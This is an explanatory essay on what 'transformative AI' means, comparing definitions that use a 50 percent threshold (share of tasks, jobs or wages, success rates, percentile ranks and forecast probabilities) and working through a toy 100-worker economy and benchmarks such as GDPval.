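# Transformative AI as a capability milestone, and what its 50 percent threshold means

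## What is transformative AI, and what does "50 percent" mean in its definitions?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, which in 2016 was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and needed a name for the developments it had in mind. Most existing names, such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence", described machines that can do what people can do. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to define the term by AI's effect on the world and leave aside questions such as whether a machine could have consciousness or emotions.

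He began with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the developments he thought had changed human life most. People had driven both largely by discovering and spreading new technologies. A funder looking for the largest possible impact can ask whether progress in a field could bring a comparable change, and he thought that in most of the causes Open Philanthropy worked on, it could not. AI might bring one if it became broad enough to outperform people in a wide array of jobs. It might also do so while remaining fairly narrow, for instance if it were very good at one branch of science and so hastened a technology that changed everything else. A name that required AI to be humanlike would exclude this narrower kind.

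Researchers had described advanced AI by its economic role before Karnofsky did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 about machines that could substitute for any human function in an organisation, and discussed them in purely economic terms. Karnofsky added a way to judge the size of AI's effect.

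### Karnofsky's two definitions

Under his Definition 1, AI counts as transformative if it sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution." Karnofsky offered this as a rough concept. Because it leaves so much to judgement, he added Definition 2, under which AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems could fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of Definition 1.
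- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide, for over 50% of total world wages, or for both.
- A technology that is itself centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

To apply the descriptions about science and about surveillance or weapons, an observer has to establish that a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened or is on its way, and identify the technology that drove it. That could take decades. The description about jobs and wages doesn't include a transition, so in principle someone could check it in the year the AI appears, by taking the world's jobs as they stood in 2016, working out which of their tasks AI can do and at what cost, and adding up the wages.

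This makes it a natural starting point for a milestone that people can forecast. Later versions also use a share of work. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers "transformative AI" to "artificial general intelligence". According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), he counts it as achieved once AI passes what he calls the "Economic Turing Test" for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs.

Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything meeting Definition 2 would quite likely meet Definition 1 as well. He gave two reasons to expect this of AI that fits the wage description. AI that could do so much of the world's work would probably be enough for a major economic transformation, and AI with such broad abilities would probably also far surpass people in some fields, so it might fit one of the other descriptions too. He did not back these opinions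 with an economic model, so the claim that AI able to do half of paid work would change society as much as industrialization did still needs a separate argument.

### How large a change counts

Three years later, in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who came across Definition 1 without already knowing the funder's work misunderstood it. He thought the mistake was understandable, because business and policy writers often discuss AI and a "4th industrial revolution". That sounds like the same idea, but they typically mean something much smaller.

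To convey the size he had in mind, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The chart grew out of an earlier project, for which he listed key aspects of well-being, looked for measures of them with estimates reaching back to about 1000 BCE, and plotted each one up to 2000 CE. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions. He left out the agricultural revolution because it mostly came before recorded history. The chart shows how big a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be, though it doesn't prove what made the measures rise.

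In the same earlier project, Muehlhauser expected that a universal cure for cancer, though a huge benefit to humanity, would have a vastly smaller impact than AI able to automate most human labour.

Muehlhauser also explained in a footnote that developments in AI over the next few decades might make the effect more or less inevitable, but that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the whole effect to arrive in that time. He suggested that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may already have been assured by 1810, although most of it still lay ahead. Someone who dates transformative AI by when its effect becomes inevitable will give a much earlier year than someone who waits for living standards to change.

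Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare the size of the changes that past technologies caused. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations but did not come into wide use across the economy. Electricity is what economists call a general purpose technology, one that starts with much room for improvement and ends up with many uses in many sectors. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were larger still, since farming changed the nature of civilization and industry began self-sustaining growth that has not stopped. On this reading, AI that did for offices what electricity did for factories would be an enormous event but would still fall short of Definition 1. In their view, nobody could reverse any of these past changes in practice, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

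They also found other definitions of the term vague. One covers AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but doesn't define "radical". Another covers anything that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which arguably already includes today's general-purpose chatbots. Karnofsky's wording is better because it names a comparison, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complain that the meaning of "comparable" is unclear. Neither they nor Muehlhauser give a number above which a change qualifies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that forecasters have often filled this gap with a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour.

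### Neighbouring terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with roughly human breadth of ability, but definitions differ in the details. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. Google DeepMind uses it for AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

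Superintelligence is a higher bar. Karnofsky uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The term now has another use in American government documents, because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so it also covers ordinary AI software.

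The meaning of "high-level machine intelligence" has changed. When Karnofsky wrote, it meant AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In later surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, it means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a far more demanding standard. The term has the AI Impacts meaning from here on.

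Karnofsky intended transformative AI to be a broader term than AGI, superintelligence or high-level machine intelligence. He reasoned that any of these, even high-level machine intelligence in its older and weaker sense, would probably satisfy the wage description, since a machine with such breadth could do most jobs. He thought AI could also be transformative without general ability, for example if it could read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. He was less sure that AI would qualify if it made surveillance cheap by reducing the labour of interpreting large amounts of data.

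*Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, says that AGI and superintelligence refer to capabilities, while transformative AI refers to effects. This is right about Definition 1 but only partly right about Definition 2, because the wage description describes a capability, as most definitions of AGI do.

Karnofsky would have had to define a threshold even if he had used the term "AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that some definitions of AGI can count the same system as AGI or not, depending on how they are applied, and that more evidence about capability cannot fix this. Recent events fit this argument. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too.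 The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Part of the confusion comes from running together three things that can happen years apart. Sarma and colleagues separate them as stages:

- Capability: an AI system that can do the thing in question exists, probably inside the company that built it.
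- Deployment: people use that capability widely, in products or in their daily work.
- Transformation: the use of AI begins to have a measurable effect, at significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance of power between states.

The gaps between the stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. There can also be a gap at the start, because a developer may keep a system in-house for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Even the capability stage is hard to date with confidence, because a test can show that AI does a narrow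 task well without showing that it can do a whole job.

Some apparent disagreements disappear when the stages are considered separately. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and they may both be correct.

The stages matter to governments because different policies need different triggers. A system that helps people carry out cyberattacks can do serious harm before many people have access to it, so safety and security measures have to be tied to capability. Policies on work and education can wait for economic effects to appear, which gives officials more time to watch and adjust. In wargames held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

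Karnofsky's definitions fall at opposite ends of this sequence, with Definition 1 at the transformation stage and the wage description at the capability stage. The wage description includes a condition about cost that makes deployment more likely, but an AI system could meet the description in a laboratory while nearly everyone carried on working as before. Sarma and colleagues themselves classify transformative AI by its large-scale impact rather than by capability thresholds, which fits Definition 1 but does not account for the wage description.

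### Four meanings of "50 percent"

The phrase "50 percent capability point" has no agreed definition. It can refer to any threshold that AI passes when it reaches half of some measure, so its meaning is unclear unless the writer names the measure. The 50 percent figure has at least four uses in the literature on AI milestones, and one of them does not describe capability.

The 50 percent can be a share of work. If a bakery has twenty tasks each morning and a new machine can do ten of them, the machine covers 50 percent of the tasks. But if those ten tasks take only one hour of an eight-hour shift, it covers about 12 percent of the working time, so a share of work means little without knowing how the tasks were counted. Karnofsky's wage description is a threshold of this kind, with tasks weighted by what employers pay for them.

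The 50 percent can also be a success rate. A learner driver who parks successfully on five attempts out of ten has a 50 percent success rate at parking. That figure measures how reliably she parks and doesn't measure how many other things she can do. The research organisation METR uses a success rate in its "50 percent time horizon", which is the length of task at which it predicts an AI system will succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need.

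A percentage can also describe a rank among people. A runner who finishes ahead of half the field in a town race is at the 50 percent mark of that field, but the same time might put her last among professionals. Definitions that compare AI with a "typical" worker imply such a rank without stating the number. How capable the AI must be then depends on whether the chosen comparison group is all adults, people trained in the job, or the best in the profession.

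Finally, "50 percent" can be the probability that something happens by a date. A forecaster who gives 2047 as the median date for high-level machine intelligence thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will exist by then, and the machines would still have to do every task rather than half of them.

These uses can appear together in one document. In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues propose that policymakers rethink their assumptions if AI systems have substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research, which is a share of work. They also cite METR's estimate that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent time horizon of nearly five hours, where 50 percent is a success rate. And they report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put a 50 percent probability on high-level machine intelligence by 2047. A single forecast could combine all three uses by giving an even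 chance that by 2035 AI will succeed half the time at tasks that earn half of world wages. Raising the required success rate to 99 percent would make that milestone much harder to reach, even with the stated probability and share of wages unchanged.

There are other 50 percent marks besides these four. Sarma and colleagues describe a scale, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, that scores AI against the abilities of a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. AI has therefore already passed 50 percent capability on this scale, but the score does not measure what share of jobs or wages GPT-5 could cover.

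## Half of what: tasks, jobs or wages?

To say what share of human work AI can do, someone has to list the work, judge which items on the list AI can do, and decide how much each item counts. The result is the coverage share, which is the weighted sum of the tasks AI can do divided by the weighted sum of all the tasks on the list:

C = Σ wᵢaᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of task i, and aᵢ is 1 if AI can do that task to a stated standard and 0 if it can't. The weight could be the number of people who do the task, the hours they spend on it or the wages they earn from it. If every task has a weight of 1, C is the share of tasks that AI can do. AI reaches a 50 percent milestone of this kind when C reaches 0.5.

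Two people can agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether C has reached half, because they may have chosen different weights, units (such as whole jobs instead of tasks) or lists.

### An economy of 100 workers

A small invented economy is enough to show how far the choices matter.

| Occupation | Workers | Wage each | Total wages | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
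|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 20% | 19% |
| Professionals | 20 | 120 | 2,400 | 20% | 45% |
| Manual workers | 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 50% | 28% |
| Carers | 10 | 40 | 400 | 10% | 8% |
| All | 100 | | 5,300 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose AI can do all the clerical and professional work and none of the rest. It can then do 40 of the 100 jobs, which is below the 50 percent threshold. But those jobs account for 3,400 of the 5,300 paid in wages, or 64 percent, so AI passes the threshold if we measure by wages.

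Now suppose the AI fails at one task in ten in each of those office jobs. If wages are spread evenly over the tasks in a job, it covers nine tenths of 3,400, or 58 percent of wage-weighted tasks. If every worker counts equally, it covers 36 percent of tasks. It covers no whole jobs, because every job includes something it can't do.

The 58 percent figure depends on a guess that pay is spread evenly across the work in each job. Employers pay for whole jobs, so a payroll doesn't show what each task is worth. If the tenth of a professional's work that AI can't do accounts for half of the pay, coverage drops from 58 to 40 percent. Weighting tasks by wages therefore requires a rule for dividing up the pay. Splitting it by hours is probably easiest, but hours don't show what each task is worth either.

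Tasks can be divided further, into instances. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, distinguishes a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, which is one contract review. In the paper's economic model, AI takes over work instance by instance, so lawyers review some contracts with AI and others without it. Someone who counts instances can let aᵢ be a fraction, while someone who counts whole tasks has to decide whether AI that can handle routine contracts but not unusual ones can "review contracts". With the same weights, coverage by whole jobs can never be higher than coverage by tasks, because AI has to do every task in a job before the job counts.

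### Karnofsky's wage clause

AI fits Karnofsky's wage description if it can do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, more than half of world wages that year, or both. Two systems with no skills in common could therefore both qualify. In the 100-worker economy, the AI that does all the office work qualifies through wages. A fleet of robots that could do all the manual and care work, but no office work, would qualify through jobs, since that work accounts for 60 percent of jobs, though only 36 percent of wages.

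The definition also leaves unclear when tasks "account for" a job. If an AI fails at one office task in ten, one reader could count every office job because the AI can do most of the tasks in each, while another could count none because it can't do any of the jobs completely. Karnofsky admitted that the definition was "far from precise". He meant it partly to help people imagine how they would judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived. It works for that, but it would be hard to use to settle a bet.

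The description also sets conditions on human help and cost. The word "unaided" excludes a lot of useful AI. If a tool lets ten professionals do the work of twenty but can't do any of it without a professional in charge, it adds nothing to the coverage share. Korinek and colleagues' model includes a separate quantity for the share of AI use that automates work rather than augmenting the people who do it. The cost condition excludes AI that can do a professional's work but costs five times the professional's salary.

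### Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's definition

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) also use a 50 percent threshold in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a survey of people who attended three AI conferences in 2018. They define transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans for 50 percent or more of economically useful work. They say in a footnote that researchers in AI strategy had not agreed on how much change should count, so the figure is the paper's own.

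Because "replacing" is something that happens in workplaces, AI that could do half of all work but that nobody used would fail this definition, though it would meet Karnofsky's wage clause. The tool that lets ten professionals do the work of twenty might fail Karnofsky's clause because it doesn't work unaided, but meet this definition because it may well replace ten people.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the phrase "transformative AI" out of their survey questions and instead asked when it would be feasible for AI systems to do a given percentage of human tasks at or above the level of a typical human. This question is about capability and, as they report it, includes no condition about cost. They defined human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do" and distinguished tasks from jobs. In their example, AI might be able to do half of the tasks a lawyer typically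 performs without replacing the lawyer.

They state no weights. Read literally, "all unique tasks" means that each kind of task counts once, so driving a lorry counts for as much as tuning a harpsichord. The result of such a count depends on how finely the work is divided. Suppose someone divides the work of the 100-worker economy into 60 professional tasks, 20 clerical, 10 manual and 10 caring. The office AI covers 80 percent. If someone else splits the manual work into 100 tasks, coverage falls to 42 percent, although neither the AI nor the economy has changed. Some respondents may have pictured a count of this kind and others may have thought of hours or jobs, so they may have been answering slightly different questions when they forecast the 50 percent mark.

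The 50 percent question was about AI systems collectively, so a large collection of specialised programs could meet the threshold. For 90 and 99 percent, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked about a single broadly capable system. They didn't ask this at 50 percent because they did not think it feasible for such a broad system to do only half of human tasks. That assumption has not held up well, since general-purpose language models now do some of the tasks in a great many occupations and can't do others.

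### Mann's economic Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its side of a conversation from a person's. In July 2025, on Lenny's Podcast, Ben Mann described a version that replaces the questioner with an employer (*Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, 2025, a machine-made transcript of the episode). The employer contracts an agent for a month, or three months, to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and "it turns out to be a machine rather than a person", the machine has passed for that role.

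Mann extended the test from one role to the economy by proposing a "market basket of jobs", modeled on the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. His 50 percent mark applies to that basket, with each job weighted by money. He said that he didn't come up with the test. He had discussed economic Turing tests a month earlier on the No Priors podcast, according to the episode description of *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025). The episode page for the July interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, presents the test as one for AGI, though in the interview Mann called AGI a loaded term that he tends to avoid.

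The test has an advantage over the other two definitions because its unit is a whole job, so nobody has to list the job's tasks or divide up its pay. An employer who has watched someone work for three months will also have noticed things that a list of tasks leaves out, such as whether they remember what they agreed to in the first week.

But hiring decisions are an imprecise measure. Employers often hire imperfect people, so one might hire the AI that fails at a tenth of its tasks, because a colleague can do those, while another might turn it down. The AI covers 64 percent of money-weighted jobs in the 100-worker economy if all the employers of clerks and professionals would hire it, and none if they all refuse. Mann didn't say how many employers have to agree, or what the agent should charge. His idea that the employer finds out only afterwards that the agent is a machine also makes sense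 only for remote work, since an employer would notice a robot on a building site.

Mann said that the exact thresholds don't matter much. He cares whether AI is transforming society and the economy, but his test measures whether employers would hire the machine. He connected the two by predicting that once AI passes the test, it will have massive effects on world GDP and employment, even though institutions are slow to change.

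With the clauses set side by side, the three definitions have little in common apart from the number 50:

| | Karnofsky | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Mann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tasks or full-time jobs, depending on the reading | "Work" in the definition, tasks in the survey | Whole jobs |
| Weights | Number of jobs, or wages | None stated | Money |
| List | The world's work in 2016 | Whatever people currently do for pay | A basket of jobs, contents not stated |
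| Standard | Performs the tasks unaided | Typical human or better, in the survey | An employer would hire it after a trial |
| Cost | About the same as employing people | None stated | Left to the employer |
| Ability or use | Ability | Use in the definition, ability in the survey | Ability, shown in a trial job |

### A fixed list or a current one

Karnofsky fixed his list to the work that existed in 2016. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote "currently", which meant 2018 to their respondents but would mean 2026 to someone using the definition today. Mann didn't say whether he meant the work of a fixed year or of the present day, though statisticians do revise an inflation basket as buying habits change.

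Whether AI ever reaches half can depend on when the list of tasks is drawn up. In a farming country two centuries ago, a list of paid work would have consisted largely of ploughing, sowing and reaping by hand. Machines can now do most of that work, but hardly anyone in a rich country still earns a living by reaping with a scythe, so the task has almost no weight on a list of today's work. If a list contains only what people still do for pay, every task drops off it once machines have taken it over completely. Coverage on such a list counts only the work that AI could do but isn't yet doing, so an economy in which AI did nearly everything could score close to zero.

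Someone could avoid this by keeping automated tasks on the list and weighting them by what buyers now spend on them. The weights would still move, because automated work gets cheaper. Korinek and colleagues have a formula for this. A task's share of total spending is

s = ω × (c ÷ P)^(1−σ)

where ω is the task's share of spending in a base period, c is what the task costs now, P is the general price level, and σ measures how readily buyers switch towards whatever has become cheaper. They set σ at 0.5, which means that buyers don't switch much. Halve the price of contract reviews and people will buy more of them, but not twice as many. With that value, a task whose cost falls to a quarter of its old level relative to prices in general ends up with half its old share of spending.

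Suppose AI cuts the cost of all office work in the 100-worker economy to a quarter of its previous level, while manual and care work cost the same as before. Treating the wage bill as total spending, office work falls from 64 percent of the total to 47 percent, or to 15 percent if its cost falls to a hundredth. The AI can still do everything it could do before, but it is now below half on a list with current weights.

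This result depends on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates range from below one to above one. If σ were one, the share wouldn't change. If it were two, buyers would shift so much towards the cheaper work that the same fall in cost to a quarter would raise its share to 88 percent. So a current list won't necessarily shrink AI's coverage, but it will if people mostly have as many contract reviews as they want.

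Pay changes as well. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, wages in 2030 are 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34 percent higher in all other occupations. Applied to the 100 workers, those changes would reduce the office share of wages from 64 to 54 percent before anyone changed occupation.

A scenario in the same model specifies, among other things, how many new tasks for people appear for each task AI automates. Suppose there are 100 tasks of equal weight at the start, and automated tasks stay on the list. If each automated task brings one new task for people, AI reaches half only after automating 100 tasks, as many as there were at the start. If each brings two, the share covered after A automated tasks is A ÷ (100 + 2A), which approaches one half but never reaches it. Nobody knows whether two is realistic, but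 the possibility makes a current list of tasks an awkward basis for a milestone.

A share of current output can also exaggerate how much of the earlier work AI has taken over. In the same interview, Mann said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote about 95 percent of the code, and then put it another way: "we write 10x more code or 20x more code." If it is 20 times more, the 5 percent that people write is as much code as the whole team used to write. AI would have added an enormous amount of code without reducing the amount people write. Mann also said that Fin, a customer-service agent, resolves 82 percent of queries without a person, and that staff can now take on difficult cases they would once have had to drop. These are a vendor's figures (Fin also sponsored the episode, according to Lenny's Newsletter), and they don't show how much of the earlier work AI has taken over.

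A fixed list is better for a milestone that someone will have to declare passed or not, because the list doesn't change as AI improves, but it does become outdated. A judge in 2040 would have to use job descriptions from 2016 to decide whether AI could do jobs that no longer exist, and a yes wouldn't mean that AI could do half of what people were doing in 2040. Someone who wants to know how much people still depend on work that AI can't do needs the current list, and should expect the answer to go down as well as up.

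### Physical work, and whose wages count

"Half of work" and "half of cognitive work" are easy to confuse. Korinek and colleagues separate workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) from everyone else, such as electricians and construction workers. Only the cognitive group is directly exposed to AI in their model. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. In their extreme scenario, AI performs "almost half of today's cognitive work" by then. If clerks and professionals are the cognitive workers among the 100, half of their work accounts for 32 percent of all wages.

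All three 50 percent definitions count physical work, so whether AI can meet them without robots depends on how unequal pay is. In the example, office AI covers 64 percent of wages because professionals earn four times as much as manual workers. If manual pay doubled from 30 to 60, the office share would be exactly 50 percent, and the same AI would just miss Karnofsky's "over 50%" threshold.

Half is much easier to reach if the list includes only jobs that people can do remotely, as the surprise in Mann's test more or less requires. AI that could do only the professionals' work would cover 71 percent of remote wages but 45 percent of all wages, so it would meet the threshold only if the list were restricted. A remote-only milestone can still be useful as long as nobody reports it as half of human work.

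Karnofsky's clause refers to the whole world, so differences in pay between countries matter as well as those between occupations. If we add a second, poorer country with 100 workers, of whom 90 are farm labourers earning 5 each and 10 are clerks earning 10 each, the office AI's coverage across both countries falls from 40 to 25 percent of jobs, but only from 64 to 60 percent of wages. A "world" milestone is therefore mostly about rich countries if it is weighted by wages, and mostly about countries with many low-paid workers if it is weighted by jobs.

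The result also depends on the method of currency conversion. A wage in a poor country usually buys more locally than the exchange rate suggests. If an adjustment for local prices doubled the poorer country's wages, the office AI would cover 56 percent. The cost condition also gets harder to apply, because AI that replaces a clerk for 30 a year saves money where clerks earn 50 but not where they earn 10.

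Measuring by wages also leaves out a good deal of work because it is unpaid. It counts the work of the ten paid carers in the example, but not that of a daughter who looks after her father at home or a family that farms its own land and eats what it grows. AI could transform this unpaid work without changing the coverage share.

### What a published basket of jobs would settle

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) lists needs that kept coming up in conversations at a conference, including more metrics of AI capabilities and more theory about them. He offers his own suggestions as very tentative guesses.

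The 50 percent definitions rightly consider the whole of human work, but they are too ambiguous to serve as metrics. Two careful people could apply any of them to the same AI and disagree about whether it qualifies. Benchmarks give definite scores, but only on narrow sets of problems, so people still have to argue about what those scores mean for the wider world.

The closest thing so far to Mann's basket is probably GDPval, a set of tests that OpenAI published in 2025. It covers 44 knowledge-work occupations in nine industries. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, presented the results as evidence that AI systems were extremely close to fitting into about 44 niches in the economy just as people do. That is a lot to infer from a test of selected tasks. The AI that fails at one task in ten would score very well on most samples of office work but still couldn't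 do any of the jobs alone. GDPval also doesn't test the work of the manual workers in the example, or most of the carers' work.

A basket built for the purpose could go further. Its publisher would list occupations from every part of the economy, with the number of workers and their pay in a stated year and set of countries. The publisher would also set rules for dividing each job into tasks, dividing each wage among those tasks, and handling unpaid work. Two people with the same test results would then get the same coverage share. They could also report separate shares by jobs and by wages, with and without physical work, so readers could see how much of a disagreement came from the weights. This would resolve most of the ambiguity, but the basket would be tedious to put together, which may be why nobody seems to have done it.

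Once a basket is public, developers can train their systems on work that resembles it, and the systems' scores may rise faster than their ability at other work. Mann claimed in the interview that AI saturates a new benchmark within six to twelve months of its release. That is too sweeping as a general rule, but the worry about training to the test is reasonable. To limit this, the publisher could release the occupations and weights but keep the test cases secret.

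The coverage share is also a poor guide to what happens to the people whose work AI partly covers. Korinek and colleagues describe recent research that treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks needing different amounts of expertise, though they leave it out of their own model. In work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, automating the inexpert tasks raises the expertise the remaining job requires and the wage it pays, while automating the expert tasks lowers both. Two AI systems could therefore each cover half of the same occupation, with one raising its workers' wages and the other lowering them.

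Even with the most detailed basket, someone has to decide how well AI must do each task before its aᵢ changes from 0 to 1.

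## How well must AI do a task before the task counts?

Suppose an AI drafts reports for an insurance company. A busy manager might accept nearly all of them, an experienced adjuster might prefer her own version half the time, and a client might reject any report with a wrong figure. The three could disagree about whether AI can do the task because they judge the same reports by different standards.

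Researchers have used at least four standards for judging whether AI can do a task. Some compare its performance with that of people at a given rank. Others ask whether experts prefer its work to a professional's, whether a client would accept the work, or how closely the AI's abilities match those of the human mind.

### Rank among people

The best-known standard based on rank comes from a group at Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, set out a ladder of six levels:

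| Level | Name | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than every human |

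Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately. The chess computer Deep Blue is an Exceptional narrow system, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a Superhuman one. To earn a rating, a general system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but it doesn't have to do physical work. In September 2023, they judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at a few things, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI".

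The word "skilled" makes the standard much stricter. To rate an AI's English writing, Morris and colleagues would compare the AI only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Most people can't translate a contract from Finnish, so an AI that managed a few sentences would beat most people, but it would have to be a decent translator to beat half of those who have the skill.

Beating half of skilled adults is also different from doing half of their tasks. Suppose bookkeeping consists of ten equally important tasks. One AI is as good as the median bookkeeper at all ten. Another is better than any bookkeeper at five of them and useless at the rest. If the pass mark is the 50th percentile, the first AI covers 100 percent of bookkeeping and the second covers 50 percent. At the 90th percentile, the first covers nothing and the second still covers 50 percent. A complete milestone therefore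 needs both a percentile for how good the work must be and a coverage share for how much of the work must be that good.

Morris and colleagues specify the percentile but decline to specify the share of tasks that a general system has to pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably not 100 percent. "Competent AGI" is therefore much more demanding than AI that can do half of cognitive tasks, even though both descriptions may include the number 50. It is also more demanding than matching a typical worker, because few people are at least average at everything their profession does. If ten skills were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be in the top half for all ten. Skills tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher.

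A rank also doesn't show whether the work is good enough to use. Nearly all clerks can copy an address correctly, so an AI well below the median clerk might still be worth having. The median professional may not pick shares well enough to justify the fee, and if so, neither would an AI that matched that performance.

The median can also change. If bookkeepers start using AI and get better at their work, an AI system that stays the same will rank lower against them. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison should be allowed to use tools, including AI tools. They think the answer may depend on the task, and say it makes sense to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids.

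Morris and colleagues describe what a test for these levels should look like but don't propose one, so no official score shows which level a 2026 model has reached. The closest evidence comes from tests that compare AI's work with a professional's.

### Preference of expert judges

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on a large scale. It covers the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. These 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

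For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The judges could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts agreed 71 percent of the time, so the rankings depend a good deal on taste.

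In the original results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the top score had risen to 74 percent by February 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI has since made an internal successor to the benchmark, with longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this successor than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which gives no absolute score for either model.

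A rate of 50 percent wins and ties is slightly below parity, because ties count in the AI's favor. Suppose the judges call a tie in 20 percent of comparisons, and the AI wins 30 percent and loses 50 percent. Its rate of wins and ties is 50 percent, but the professional wins more often. If the two were equally good, each would win 40 percent and the AI's rate would be 60 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro exceeded both the 50 percent threshold and parity, because its 74 percent rate consisted of 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties.

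The rate is also an average over all the tasks. An AI could reach 50 percent by winning every comparison on half of the tasks and losing every one on the others, or by winning half of its comparisons on every task. In the first case, it is clear which tasks someone could hand over to the AI. In the second case it isn't, because the AI's work on any given task is worse than the professional's half the time. To convert these results into a coverage share, someone would have to decide how often AI must win at a task before the task counts.

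The professionals in GDPval were probably better than average for their occupations, since OpenAI looked for people with a record of promotion and recognition. An AI that matched them might therefore be above the 50th percentile of everyone who does the job. But a win against one expert's work doesn't show how many others the AI would have beaten.

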